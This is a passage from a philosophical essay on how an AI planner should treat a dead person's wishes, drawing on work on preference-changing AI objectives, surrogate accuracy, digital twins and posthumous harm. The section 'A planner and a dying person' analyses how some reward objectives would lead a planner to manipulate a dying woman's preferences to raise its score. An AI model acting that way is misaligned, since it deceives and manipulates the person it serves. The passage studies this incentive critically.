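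A designer has to say whose judgement counts. Let R(t, θ) be the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and let H be the number of steps. Three of the candidate objectives are

- real-time reward: Σ R(t, θ at step t)
- final reward: Σ R(t, θ at step H)
- initial reward: Σ R(t, θ at step 0)

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
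|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards the AI for changing her |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the AI | Gives up on helping her to improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how she changes | Often allows almost no action |
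| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the right version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often allows only inaction |

They also show that mathematics alone isn't enough to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. In a companion example with the same numbers as Bob's, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge at the time but is glad of it afterwards. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, though many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob.

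### A planner and a dying person

Carroll and colleagues' examples are about living people. What follows is an inference from their model.

Suppose Ada has three years to live. The planner could spend the first year persuading her to stop caring what happens to her things, perhaps by telling her every evening that gardens don't need tending. She rates an ordinary year at 0.7 and would rate the year of persuasion at 0. Once persuaded, she would rate every year at 1, whatever happened in it. After she dies, the planner either removes her from its calculations or keeps using her last utility function for another fifty years.

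| Objective | After her death | Leave her alone | Persuade her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Removal | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Real-time reward | Retained function | 37.1 | 52.0 |
| Final reward | Removal | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Final reward | Retained function | 37.1 | 53.0 |
| Initial reward | Retained function | 37.1 | 36.4 |

Under final reward, persuasion always raises the total score, because only the contented Ada at the end does the scoring, and she gives the year of persuasion a 1 as well. Under real-time reward, persuasion raises the total only if the planner keeps using her reward function after she dies. Three years of perfect scores are too few to make up for what the year of persuasion loses, but fifty more are easily enough. The planner needs no ill will to do this, since making a dying woman easy to satisfy gives up little and raises its score for decades.

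A theorem in Carroll and colleagues' paper suggests that the result would hold for other numbers. It covers simple cases with two sets of preferences, where the AI can move the person from the first to the second and nothing can move her back. Under real-time reward, the AI has an incentive to cause the change if it looks far enough ahead and can earn a higher average score after the change than without it. A change shortly before death is hard to undo because little time remains, and retaining her function after she dies gives the AI a long future in which to earn the higher score.

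If the planner is already running while Ada is alive, "do what she last wanted" is close to the final-reward objective, and the planner could change her wishes before she dies. This is awkward for a designer who chose last-held wishes because they can't change after death.

Initial reward avoids the problem in this example because the Ada who judges is the one who existed before the persuasion began. *Alignment* consults the person as she was before superhuman AI existed for the same reason, since such an AI can't manipulate someone in the past. But the planner then ignores real changes of mind. If Ada had decided in her last year, after long talks with Ben, that he should have his light, a planner that learned her preferences when she was 70 would still protect the tree. The same numbers could describe a planner wearing her down or a friend helping her make peace with Ben, just as Bob's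 numbers also describe Diana.

Other objectives give strange results when the person can die. The constrained objective forbids the planner from altering the course that a person's preferences would have taken without it. If a designer represents death as the last change in that course, the planner is not allowed to call an ambulance for Ada, because saving her would alter the course. ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of Ada that could have existed, so the version who loved the oak most could permanently prevent it from being felled, unless Ben would have felled it without the planner.

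A more practical safeguard is to accept a late change only if Ada approved of the influence both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues discuss a condition of this kind, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for judging nudges. The planner would have to ask her beforehand and keep her answer somewhere it couldn't edit. The condition would rule out the evening remarks about gardens, but also some changes that she would have been grateful for, as Diana was.

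### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

Ben could be wrong about what Ada would want now, even though he might seem the natural person to ask. Researchers have tested people in his position many times, because relatives often decide for patients who can't. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 such studies. Researchers described a hypothetical illness to a patient, such as a stroke that leaves her in a coma and on a ventilator, and asked which treatments she would want. Separately, they asked her surrogate, the person who would decide for her, to predict her answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

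Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint. Several studies found that doctors did worse than either group. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports similar results for its own set of studies, with a median agreement of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%.

Even these figures overstate how well surrogates know the patient, because many of the questions are easy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) put stroke scenarios to 200 patient-surrogate pairs and found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everybody would have done better. The study also measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement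 and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, so the surrogates' knowledge of the particular patient added almost nothing to their knowledge of what people in general want.

Shalowitz and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale. They used opinion surveys to write a crude rule: a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. This suggests that Ada's planner may do no worse by relying on what strangers want than by asking Ben, at least on subjects where most people agree, though trees are probably not such a subject.

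The evidence is mixed on whether it would have helped if Ada and Ben had discussed her preferences. The 2006 review found that such discussions didn't make surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies that suggest otherwise. In one, with 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy on average. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about her values. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports earlier research in which the only apparent effect of discussion was that surrogates were less likely to say they didn't know. If that holds generally, a planner that consults Ben should be careful about relying on his confidence, since a few conversations with Ada may have increased it without improving his accuracy.

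### Predictors of what a patient would want

If a rule based on opinion surveys can predict a patient's choices as well as a spouse can, a better statistical model might predict them more accurately. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and the treatments they would choose. When a patient couldn't speak for herself, the model would estimate her choice from the answers of people like her.

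The standard objection is that this isn't her choice in any sense that matters. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) puts it in terms of autonomy: the decision should rest on the patient's own values, not on what usually goes with her age, race or income. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be a language model further trained on what the patient herself left behind, such as her social media posts.

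*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised version too, and a dilemma like the one in its title can be constructed for Ada. If her messages clearly state what should happen to the oak after her death, Ben can read them and needs no predictor. If they don't, the predictor has nothing of hers on the subject and must rely on data about other people. But this seems to overlook indirect evidence. Ada might have left hundreds of remarks about gardens, ancestors and waste, none of them decisive, and a model that used them all could predict her wishes better than Ben could after skimming them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalisation, and notes that in many medical cases no option is clearly best, so the right choice depends on how the particular patient would weigh the risks. The same is true of Ada's garden.

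Most people who have made medical decisions for a patient support using a preference predictor, provided it doesn't replace them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided by the patient's best interests, not by what the patient would have chosen. A main theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Others worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minorities. The view that surrogates should determine how the decision is made would worry Ada more than Ben, who wants the tree down.

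### Language models as stand-ins

Hibbard proposed learning a model of each person that is good enough to converse with. This resembles what researchers now call a digital twin, a language model given one person's data so that it answers as she would. Early results looked good. In one study, researchers built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and the twins matched people's answers to a social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. In a second study, researchers used questionnaires to build twins of over 2,000 people. These twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy the people themselves achieved when asked again.

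For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked the people from the second study new questions. They ran 19 pre-registered studies with 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Each digital twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so an error of one point on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

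| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

On a seven-point scale, the full twins were off by about 1.5 points on average, and a model given no information about the person was off by about 1.6. The correlations show that the 500 answers helped the twins tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers lean towards stereotypes and are more rational than people's. They suspect that the earlier studies looked better partly because those studies used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training data.

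Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used data closer to what Ada would leave behind. They gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral a person's Facebook posts and had each model fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models' answers weren't consistently better with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did worst on people with very high or very low scores, whom they often placed near the middle. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. If the weakness persists, it would matter for Ada, because someone who pays to treat an oak that will outlive her may have unusually high or low scores.

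All of these tests compared a surrogate's or twin's predictions with a living person's answers, so none of them tested predictions about the dead. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that nobody can determine what even incapacitated patients want at the time, which is why the studies use hypothetical illnesses. Most of those scenarios also concern the patient's own survival, whereas Ada's wish is about a garden she will never see again.

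Researchers could test the two targets separately. For last-held wishes, they could ask people near the end of their lives what should happen to their homes and gardens, and compare the answers with a model's predictions. For hypothetical present wishes, the closest substitute for a direct test is to freeze a model of a living person, wait ten years, give it the new facts and compare its answers with the person's. The second questionnaire study suggests a limit on how well even a perfect copy could do. If the model's 72% accuracy is 88% of how well people reproduce their own earlier answers, then people reproduce them only about 82% of the time. Some of the remaining 18% is noise and some may be drift. Researchers can't separate the two with a single repeat, but they could by repeating the questionnaire after one year and again after ten.

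## Whether a desire can still be fulfilled after its holder has died

Suppose the planner has guessed correctly that Ada wanted the oak to outlive her, and the tree is thriving thirty years after her death. To decide whether this does Ada any good, it helps to separate three ideas that people mix up in ordinary speech. A desire is fulfilled when the world is the way its holder wanted it to be. The holder is satisfied when she feels content because she believes her desire is fulfilled. She benefits when her life goes better for her.

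Even while Ada was alive, her desire could be fulfilled without her feeling satisfied, or she could feel satisfied without it being fulfilled. If the oak survived a storm while she was in hospital and nobody told her, her desire was fulfilled, but she felt no satisfaction. If Ben had felled the oak and told her it was fine, she would have felt satisfied even though the tree was gone. Now that she has died, she can't feel satisfaction, but her desire can still be fulfilled because it was about the garden, and in 2060 the oak will either be there or not. Philosophers disagree about whether fulfilling it benefits her.

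The planner's function for Ada measures only fulfilment. It gives a higher number to histories in which the oak survives, whether or not she gains anything from them. A designer who included the function to make her life go better therefore needs a reason to think that fulfilling her desire still does so after her death.

*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) describes three main theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, so nothing that happens after Ada's death can help or hurt her. Desire theorists hold that she benefits when the world is as she wants it, and in the simplest form of this theory, the oak can benefit her in 2060. Others list several goods, such as knowledge or honour, some of which may depend on events after her death. Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory, so most argue about posthumous benefit directly.

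### The missing subject

The best-known argument against posthumous benefit adapts Epicurus's remark that death is nothing to us, because when it is present we are not. Set out in full, it runs:

1. An event is intrinsically good or bad for a person at a time only if she exists at that time.
2. Ada stopped existing when she died.
3. So nothing is intrinsically good or bad for her at any later time.
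4. Nothing that happens after her death can make a difference to how well off she was before it.
5. So nothing that happens after her death benefits or harms her.

Philosophers call premise 1 the existence requirement. It includes the word "intrinsically" because causes can come before the people they affect. In Heathwood's example, a company dumps toxic waste near the home where a boy will be born two years later. The dumping may harm him even though he didn't exist at the time, because it causes an illness that is bad in itself, and he exists when he falls ill. Ada has no later period in which anything could be intrinsically bad for her.

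Some philosophers reject premise 2 and think that a person still exists for a while as a corpse. This wouldn't help Ada much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) points out that a corpse doesn't seem to have any level of welfare, not even zero. If that is right, the zero that Hibbard enters for a dead person is a convenience for the calculation, not a measure of her welfare.

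The argument is often shortened to the claim that nobody can benefit the dead, because a benefit needs a subject and the dead are not subjects. This version shows only that Ada doesn't benefit in 2060. The oak's survival in 2060 could still have made her better off in 2025, when she was alive and wanted it. Premise 4 rules that out. Ernest Partridge, one of the argument's main defenders, wrote in 1981 that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* derives the same conclusion from the claims that an event can affect a person only by having a causal effect on her and that no event has effects before it happens.

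Joan Callahan also rejects posthumous harm because there is no subject left to suffer it. *The interests of the dead* summarises Partridge's similar argument that an interest needs someone to have it, so no interests remain once that person is gone. This is a good reason not to say that Ada has an interest in the oak now, but it doesn't show that the interest she had in 2025 was only in what would happen before she died.

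### Whether a benefit must be felt

A separate argument relies on the experience requirement rather than on whether the person still exists. As Heathwood sets it out, the requirement is that nothing helps or harms a person unless it changes what she experiences. Shelly Kagan explains its appeal by asking how something could really benefit a person if it never "touches" her. Partridge, Callahan and James Stacey Taylor accept the requirement, and Taylor defends it as part of his case for hedonism.

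The two requirements agree about the dead but not about the living:

| What happens | Must she exist at the time? | Must she feel a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben fells the oak and Ada sees the stump | Harm is possible | Harm is possible |
| Ben fells it while she is in hospital, and she never finds out | Harm is possible | No harm |
| Ben fells it after she dies | No harm at that time | No harm |

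The middle row poses a problem for the experience requirement. Thomas Nagel describes a man whose friends betray and despise him behind his back while being polite to his face. If he never suffers for it, the requirement implies that he has had no misfortune. Robert Nozick imagines a machine that would give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Many people think a real life would be better for her than a life in the tank that felt exactly the same.

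A designer has a practical reason to side with Nagel and Nozick. If only Ada's experience mattered, a planner could do as well by showing her a convincing live picture of the oak as by keeping the tree. Hibbard wanted to avoid the same fault when he stopped his machines from scoring their own observations.

People who believe in posthumous harm usually start by rejecting the experience requirement, so that a person can be harmed without feeling it. They argue that if Ben can harm Ada by felling the oak while she lies unaware in hospital, it should not matter if he waits until the day after her death. Anyone who accepts the existence requirement can reply that it does matter, because Ada still existed on the earlier day. Partridge, by contrast, thinks it so clear that the dead cannot be harmed that he takes this as a reason to deny that even the living can be harmed without feeling it.

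### Harm to the person who was alive

Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher accept that harm needs a living victim, and say the victim is the person as they were before they died. On their view, if Ben fells the oak in 2031, he harms Ada as she was in 2025, when she wanted it to stand.

In the 1970s Feinberg held that a person's interests could outlast her and that the interests themselves were the real victims of harm. By 1984 he thought that this treated each interest as "a little person in its own right", and he adopted Pitcher's account instead.

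The obvious objection is that Ben's felling of the oak would have to cause something six years earlier. Heathwood answers with the example of a woman called Mia, who smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes another in five years' time, today's cigarette won't have been her last. The later cigarette causes nothing to happen today, but it makes her claim about the future false. In the same way, Ben's felling of the oak makes it true that Ada's desire in 2025 was going to be frustrated. Premise 4 of the missing-subject argument is therefore false if it covers differences of this kind, and if it covers only causal differences, conclusion 5 no longer follows.

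Taylor grants that later events can settle earlier truths but asks why being harmed should work like having smoked one's last cigarette. Heathwood replies that this follows from the desire theory. If having a frustrated desire at a time makes a person worse off at that time, and the felling makes it true that Ada had a frustrated desire in 2025, then she was worse off in 2025. This answers the complaint about causation. But the argument depends on the claim that a frustrated desire is enough for harm, which someone who doubts posthumous harm has no reason to grant.

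David Velleman doubts that events after a person's death can affect how well off she was, for a reason that applies to the living too. He thinks a person's present well-being is a fact about the present, not a relation between her present and her future. On Pitcher's account, how well off Ada was in 2025 depends partly on what a tree surgeon does in 2060, so nobody in 2025 could have worked it out, however well they knew her. That is strange, although someone who spent 2025 on a project that later came to nothing may well say that she wasted the year.

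Two other objections are weaker. Callahan objects that if a careless undertaker's victim was worse off while still alive, the undertaker would be to blame before he had done anything. But people can blame him once he has acted, whenever they think the harm occurred. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* objects that if harming people means thwarting their interests, then a teacher harms students by grading them fairly, and nobody can end a relationship without doing harm. That may be true, but a fair grade can set back a student's interests without wronging her. For the planner, the example illustrates that frustrating a wish counts against an action but doesn't automatically forbid it.

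### Distant times and distant places

One way to defend posthumous benefit is to compare time with space. While Ada was in hospital, her wish about the oak in the garden still counted, and it could be fulfilled even though she wasn't there. On this view, her desires might also be fulfilled at times when she is absent.

An opponent can object that Ada might have learned about the oak by coming home or getting a call from Ben, whereas no news from 2060 can reach her in 2025. But suppose that no news would ever have reached her. If her wish about the oak still mattered, its importance didn't come from the chance that she would hear about the tree. If it didn't matter, Ada should also have been indifferent to someone hurting Ben, as long as she never learned of it, and few people are indifferent to that.

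The comparison also shows a problem with using death as the cut-off, because what counts as the same person over time is vague. If dementia had slowly removed Ada's memories and character, some philosophers would say that the woman who wanted the oak had ceased to exist before her body died, and others would disagree. It seems odd for whether her wish still counts to depend on that dispute.

The comparison between distance in space and distance in time shows that a person's absence isn't enough to cancel a desire, so anyone who treats time differently has to say why. But it doesn't settle the matter. They may reply that a person who is distant in space still exists, while one who is distant in time may not, and that welfare requires existence. This reply restates the existence requirement, and the comparison won't change the minds of people who already find that requirement obvious. *Welfare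 and Harm After Death* rejects the requirement, arguing that events outside the span of a person's existence may affect her welfare.

Perhaps neither side has the one correct concept of fulfilment, and a person could reasonably choose one that requires her to be alive or one that doesn't. Somebody has to choose one for the planner, because it will either count the oak of 2060 for Ada or leave it out.

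### Well-being after death

Frugé (2022), in *Value after death*, goes further than Pitcher and argues that Ada can be better or worse off after she has died. He rejects the condition that a person must be alive at a given time to have well-being at that time, and defends the more permissive condition that she need only have been alive at some earlier time.

His main argument starts from a case by Jeff McMahan. A man is on a remote island when his life's work collapses at home on Friday. A shark kills him on Sunday, and the news doesn't arrive until Monday. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the man's misfortune would have been different if his work had collapsed just after he died.

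Frugé imagines an agricultural entrepreneur, Aggie, whose business collapses during a scuba diving trip off an island. Aggie's water projects lose their funding on Friday, and the contracts for high-tech farm buildings fall through over the weekend. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie, who has heard none of this news. On Monday regulators ban Aggie's genetically modified tomato, and then one product after another. In a happier case, a physicist called Albert secretly solves the problems that his ailing teacher Joan had worked on for decades, half of them before she dies and half afterwards. Frugé thinks it arbitrary to say that only the losses before Aggie's death harm Aggie, or that only the first half of Albert's work benefits Joan.

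The cases are a strong challenge to anyone who thinks that unfelt harm stops on Sunday. They are less effective against Pitcher, who can say that on all four days the failure harmed Aggie at the times when Aggie wanted the business to succeed. Frugé replies that it seems wrong for Monday's events to do their harm only before Monday. This reply relies on an intuition about when harm occurs, and people who feel sure that Joan benefits may have no firm opinion about when the benefit occurs.

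Frugé also has to explain who is better or worse off on Monday. In earlier work, he suggested that people continue as abstract objects after death. Heathwood asks why anyone should believe this, and how something that isn't conscious could fare well or badly. Frugé now leans towards treating well-being as something a person makes, which can outlast its maker. He compares it to a piece by a composer who writes a rule for turning five hundred years of city temperatures into notes, then dies just as she finishes. The piece goes on growing without her. But well-being is supposed to be good for a particular person, which a piece of music need not be, and the example doesn't show how it can still be good for that person after death.

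If well-being can change after death, it can keep changing for a very long time. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, argues that if posthumous harm is possible, a great many minor harms could turn an exceptionally good life into one that wasn't worth living. Suppose Ada's life was worth 60 units when she died, and each year without the oak lowers that by 0.1. After 600 years her life would be worth zero, and after 700 her happy life would count as a bad one. Most people would think something had gone wrong. A defender of posthumous harm could count the oak only once, as a single wish fulfilled or frustrated, so that the loss doesn't grow each year. But the harm from thousands of frustrated wishes could still add up.

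### When the benefit happens

Suppose that Ada wanted the oak in 2025, died in 2030, and that the oak is still standing in 2060. If this benefits her, there should be some answer to the question of when. Heathwood reviews the candidates:

| View | When Ada benefits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the desire | 2025 | People don't usually think they have got what they want until it happens |
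| Time of the desired event | 2060 | She doesn't exist then |
| Both times taken together | 2025 and 2060 as one scattered period | She is missing for part of it |
| No time | At no date, though she does benefit | Headaches are plainly bad at a time, so these cases need special treatment |
| Only while the two overlap | Never | It excludes every wish about what happens after death |

Placing the benefit at the time of the event also causes trouble for the living. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne recently became a Los Angeles Dodgers fan and now wishes they had won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. It would be absurd to say the loss made her worse off in 2018, when she didn't care about baseball.

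The overlap view is close to a definition in the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. It is good for a person S at time t that

at t, S desires P, and P holds

where P is some claim about the world. What this implies for Ada depends on how one writes her desire. If P is "the oak is standing", then in 2060 P holds but she desires nothing, and she gets no benefit. If P is "the oak is standing in 2060", and claims about the future can already be true, then P held in 2025 while she desired it, and she benefited in 2025. The formula therefore permits Pitcher's view unless someone adds that the event itself must happen while she still wants it.

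Programmers who agree that the oak benefits Ada could still build planners that treat it very differently, because some planners need a date for the benefit. Suppose a planner starts in 2030, just after Ada's death, adds up scores from then on, and gives each year 5% less weight than the year before. If it records one unit of benefit from the oak in 2060, that unit is worth 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. If it records the unit in 2025, when Ada had the desire, the unit is left out because the sum starts in 2030. A planner that instead scores whole histories without dating the benefit counts the unit in full.

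### Desires that have lapsed

Richard Brandt gives the best reason for requiring that a person still want an event when it happens. His six-year-old son has decided to ride a roller coaster to celebrate turning fifty. Brandt doesn't think anyone planning for the boy's lifetime good needs to take this into account. Heathwood uses the name Concurrentism for the view that a desired event counts for a person only if she still wants it when it happens. This view explains why nobody should make the son ride at fifty if he no longer wants to. It also implies that Ada's wish for the oak to outlive her doesn't count, because in 2060 she will be dead and want nothing.

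Concurrentism excludes too much, though. If Ada had wanted a treatment for the oak to succeed, its success an hour before her death would count for her even if she didn't know about it, but its success an hour after her death wouldn't. Anyone who shares McMahan's reaction to the island case will find that hard to accept. Concurrentism also gives no weight to wishes about the past, such as Fabienne's, since she didn't hold hers when the Dodgers played. That may be right for baseball, but it seems wrong for someone who hopes that her father didn't suffer when he died.

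Derek Parfit offers a narrower explanation of why people can ignore old desires. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning the person wants something only if she still wants it when the time comes. If the boy's wish was of this kind, it lapsed when he stopped wanting the ride. Other desires have no such condition, and Heathwood observes that nobody asks to be cremated on the condition that they still want it at the time.

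This is different from a desire that applies only while its holder is alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates that condition with an example in the spirit of Bernard Williams. A woman who wants to die may still want food and clothes if she is going to live, while a father wants his daughter to have a good start whether or not he is there. Williams calls the father's kind of desire categorical. The two conditions give different results when someone changes her mind during her life, so it is worth asking about both:

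| Ada's wish | Does it apply only while she is alive? | What is left after her death |
|---|---|---|
| A warm study to sit in | Yes | Nothing |
| The oak, under the lifetime wish | Yes | Nothing |
| The oak, under the lasting wish | No | The whole wish, unless it also required her to go on wanting it |

Her wish for the warm study no longer applies, so turning off the heating doesn't frustrate it, just as cancelling a picnic because of rain doesn't frustrate a wish to have one if it stays dry. The same is true of the lifetime wish for the oak.

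The roller coaster case complicates even this. Suppose the boy had said at six that he wanted the ride even if he no longer liked the idea at fifty. His desire would then be unconditional, but missing the ride still seems no loss to him. One response is that an old desire stops counting when the person changes their mind, and that dying isn't changing one's mind. Heathwood objects that the boy's desire seems just as irrelevant if he lost it through a blow to the head.

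That objection would be a problem for Ada's case if dementia had made her forget the oak before she died. But the cases also differ because the son, at fifty, has present wishes and would have to sit through the ride. It is natural to let him decide, however he lost the old desire. There is no later Ada whose wishes could replace those of the earlier one. This suggests that a person's newer desires override her old ones, and that if she has no newer desires, there is nothing to override the old ones, but it doesn't show that fulfilling the old desires would still benefit her.

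Parfit points out that most people would rather have had ten hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow, if they would remember neither. If past harms matter so little to present choices, then dating Ada's loss to 2025 might explain how the loss can exist but also make it unimportant now. The comparison may not apply, because the preference is one that patients have about their own pain. It isn't obvious that a bystander should share it, or that frustrated desires are like pain in this respect.

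### The stranger who recovers

Parfit also uses a case to test whether every fulfilled desire benefits its holder. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowledge. The desire is fulfilled, but it seems implausible that this makes Parfit's own life go better.

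Everyone in this case is alive, so the lesson is not about death. Fulfilment and benefit can come apart because the desire has too little to do with its holder's life. Desire theorists have proposed several restrictions to deal with this, and these treat the dead differently:

| Which desires can benefit a person | The stranger's cure | Ada's funeral | Ada's oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
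| Those about herself or her life (Parfit) | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Those for events that can happen only while she exists (Overvold) | No | No | No |
| Those she has made her aims by acting on them | No | Yes, if she left instructions | Yes, if the lasting wish was her aim |

Mark Overvold's restriction settles the matter by excluding everything that happens after death. He argues that it is hard to see how such events could contribute to a person's self-interest, but this gives people who don't already agree little reason to accept the restriction. It is unclear how Parfit's restriction applies to the oak, because Ada's wish might be about her if she wanted the tree she had looked after to stand, but not if she just wanted a tree to stand.

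The appeal to aims fits her case best, because it explains why paying a tree surgeon for years differs from hoping that a stranger gets well. But the planner would still need evidence, such as a bequest, that her aim extended past her death.

An inferred utility function normally doesn't record these distinctions. Ada's function could assign a number to the stranger's recovery just as it does to the oak. If the designer wants to promote only what is good for Ada, the function is too broad even while she is alive.

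### Promises and respect

Even if none of these arguments works and nobody can benefit Ada, it may still be wrong to fell the oak. Partridge holds that the living can wrong the dead but can't harm them, while Taylor holds that they can do neither.

It seems wrong to ignore a person's will or to slander her after her death. Since the most familiar way to wrong someone is to harm her, some philosophers argue that these actions may harm the dead. But Heathwood lists other explanations that could account for the wrong without any harm. Ignoring a wish about cremation might break a promise, violate a right, or involve using someone's property without her consent. It might also rest on a principle that people couldn't want everyone to follow.

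Partridge bases his explanation on what the living need. People care about what will happen after their deaths, and they make wills and ask for promises because they expect others to honor them. Alfred Nobel could set up his prizes because he trusted later generations to respect his instructions. If his heirs had ignored those instructions on the ground that he could no longer care, they would have weakened everyone's confidence in such arrangements, including their own. The living therefore have reason to keep honoring the wishes of the dead, even though doing so does not benefit Nobel.

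This works well for wills, which are public, but less well if Ben privately promised Ada on her last evening that he would leave the oak alone. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would damage no one's confidence. Many people would think that breaking it is still wrong. If so, it must be wrong because of the promise to Ada, not because promising is useful. But this raises the problem of the missing subject again, because a person who thinks Ada must exist to be harmed may also think she must exist to be wronged. One answer is that Ben owed the duty to the living woman he made the promise to. This resembles Pitcher's account of harm, except that it doesn't require Ada's life to have gone worse.

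Respect can also apply to things a person never thought about. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that degrading treatment is bad for a person in itself, even if she is in a coma and never learns of it, and that abusing a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is. Heathwood notes the common objection that what is good or bad for someone ought to connect with what she could care about. If Levenbook is right, Ada's utility function leaves out part of what the living owe her, because the wrong of degrading her doesn't depend on what she wanted.

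### What the planner should do with Ada's function

If nothing can benefit the dead and the planner exists only to benefit people, its designer should drop Ada's function when she dies. A designer who drops it because of the existence requirement can leave Ben's function alone, but one who drops it because of the experience requirement should also remove from Ben's function any desire whose fulfillment he will never notice, such as a wish that his friends be sincere. Many designers who would willingly drop Ada's function might hesitate to remove those desires from Ben's.

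If fulfilled desires can benefit people after death, as Pitcher and Frugé think, the designer should keep the part of Ada's function that didn't depend on her being alive. For a function over whole histories, one way to write the separation is

U_Ada(τ) = Σ A_t × c(s_t) + g(τ)

Here τ is the history, s_t is the state of the world at time t, and A_t is 1 while Ada is alive and 0 afterwards. The function c covers wishes such as the warm study, and g covers lasting wishes such as the one for the oak. After Ada dies, every new term in the sum is zero and the planner can't change the old ones, so only g affects how it ranks its options, and c doesn't have to be deleted.

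The hard part is finding g. In the earlier example, the planner relied on a survey of strangers and gave the lasting wish a probability of 0.28, so the oak would keep an expected value of 0.28 × 1.79, or about 0.50, on Ada's behalf. The old estimate, left unchanged, would give the oak about 1.69, mostly because of the possibility that she wanted the tree only for her lifetime. A designer who accepts the lesson of Parfit's stranger would also remove from g any wishes that had too little to do with Ada's own life or aims.

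Some designers may include people's utility functions because they think a system should act on what people want, rather than to benefit those people. They could keep g without taking a side on whether the dead can benefit. They would still need to explain why a wish should guide the planner when fulfilling it does nobody any good, and the most likely explanation is respect for the person who had it.

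If promises and respect are the only grounds, a utility function is a poor way to represent them. Ada's function would give the oak more weight the more strongly she felt about it, whether or not anyone had agreed to protect it. A promise binds the person who made it to do what he said, so the designer should replace her function with a record of such commitments. If Ben gave his word, he has a duty to leave the oak standing, and the planner shouldn't help him break it. If the company that sold the planner assured Ada that it would look after the tree, the company has a duty of its own. If nobody promised her anything, there may only be a duty to take her known wishes seriously before felling the tree.

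## How much the wishes of the dead should count against those of the living

Suppose the designer keeps the part of Ada's function that covers her lasting wishes, either because fulfilling them benefits her or out of respect. The planner still has to weigh those wishes against Ben's. Based on her bequest, it assigns a probability of about 90% to her having wanted the oak to outlive her, so the expected value of keeping the tree for her is 0.90 × 1.79, or about 1.61. If the light is worth 1.4 to Ben, the planner keeps the oak when it gives their wishes equal weight, and fells it if Ada's wishes get less than about 87% of the weight of his.

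The closest philosophical debate is about desires that a living person used to have.

### Desires that a living person has given up

R. M. Hare classified preferences by when a person holds them and when the thing she wants would happen. If Ada wanted something in 2025 for that same moment, she had a now-for-now preference. If in 2025 she wanted something to happen in 2060, her preference was about the future, and in 2060 it becomes what Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, calls a past-for-now preference. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether people who want to satisfy preferences in proportion to their strength should always, sometimes or never treat past-for-now preferences on a par with present ones, and he finds a serious problem with each answer.

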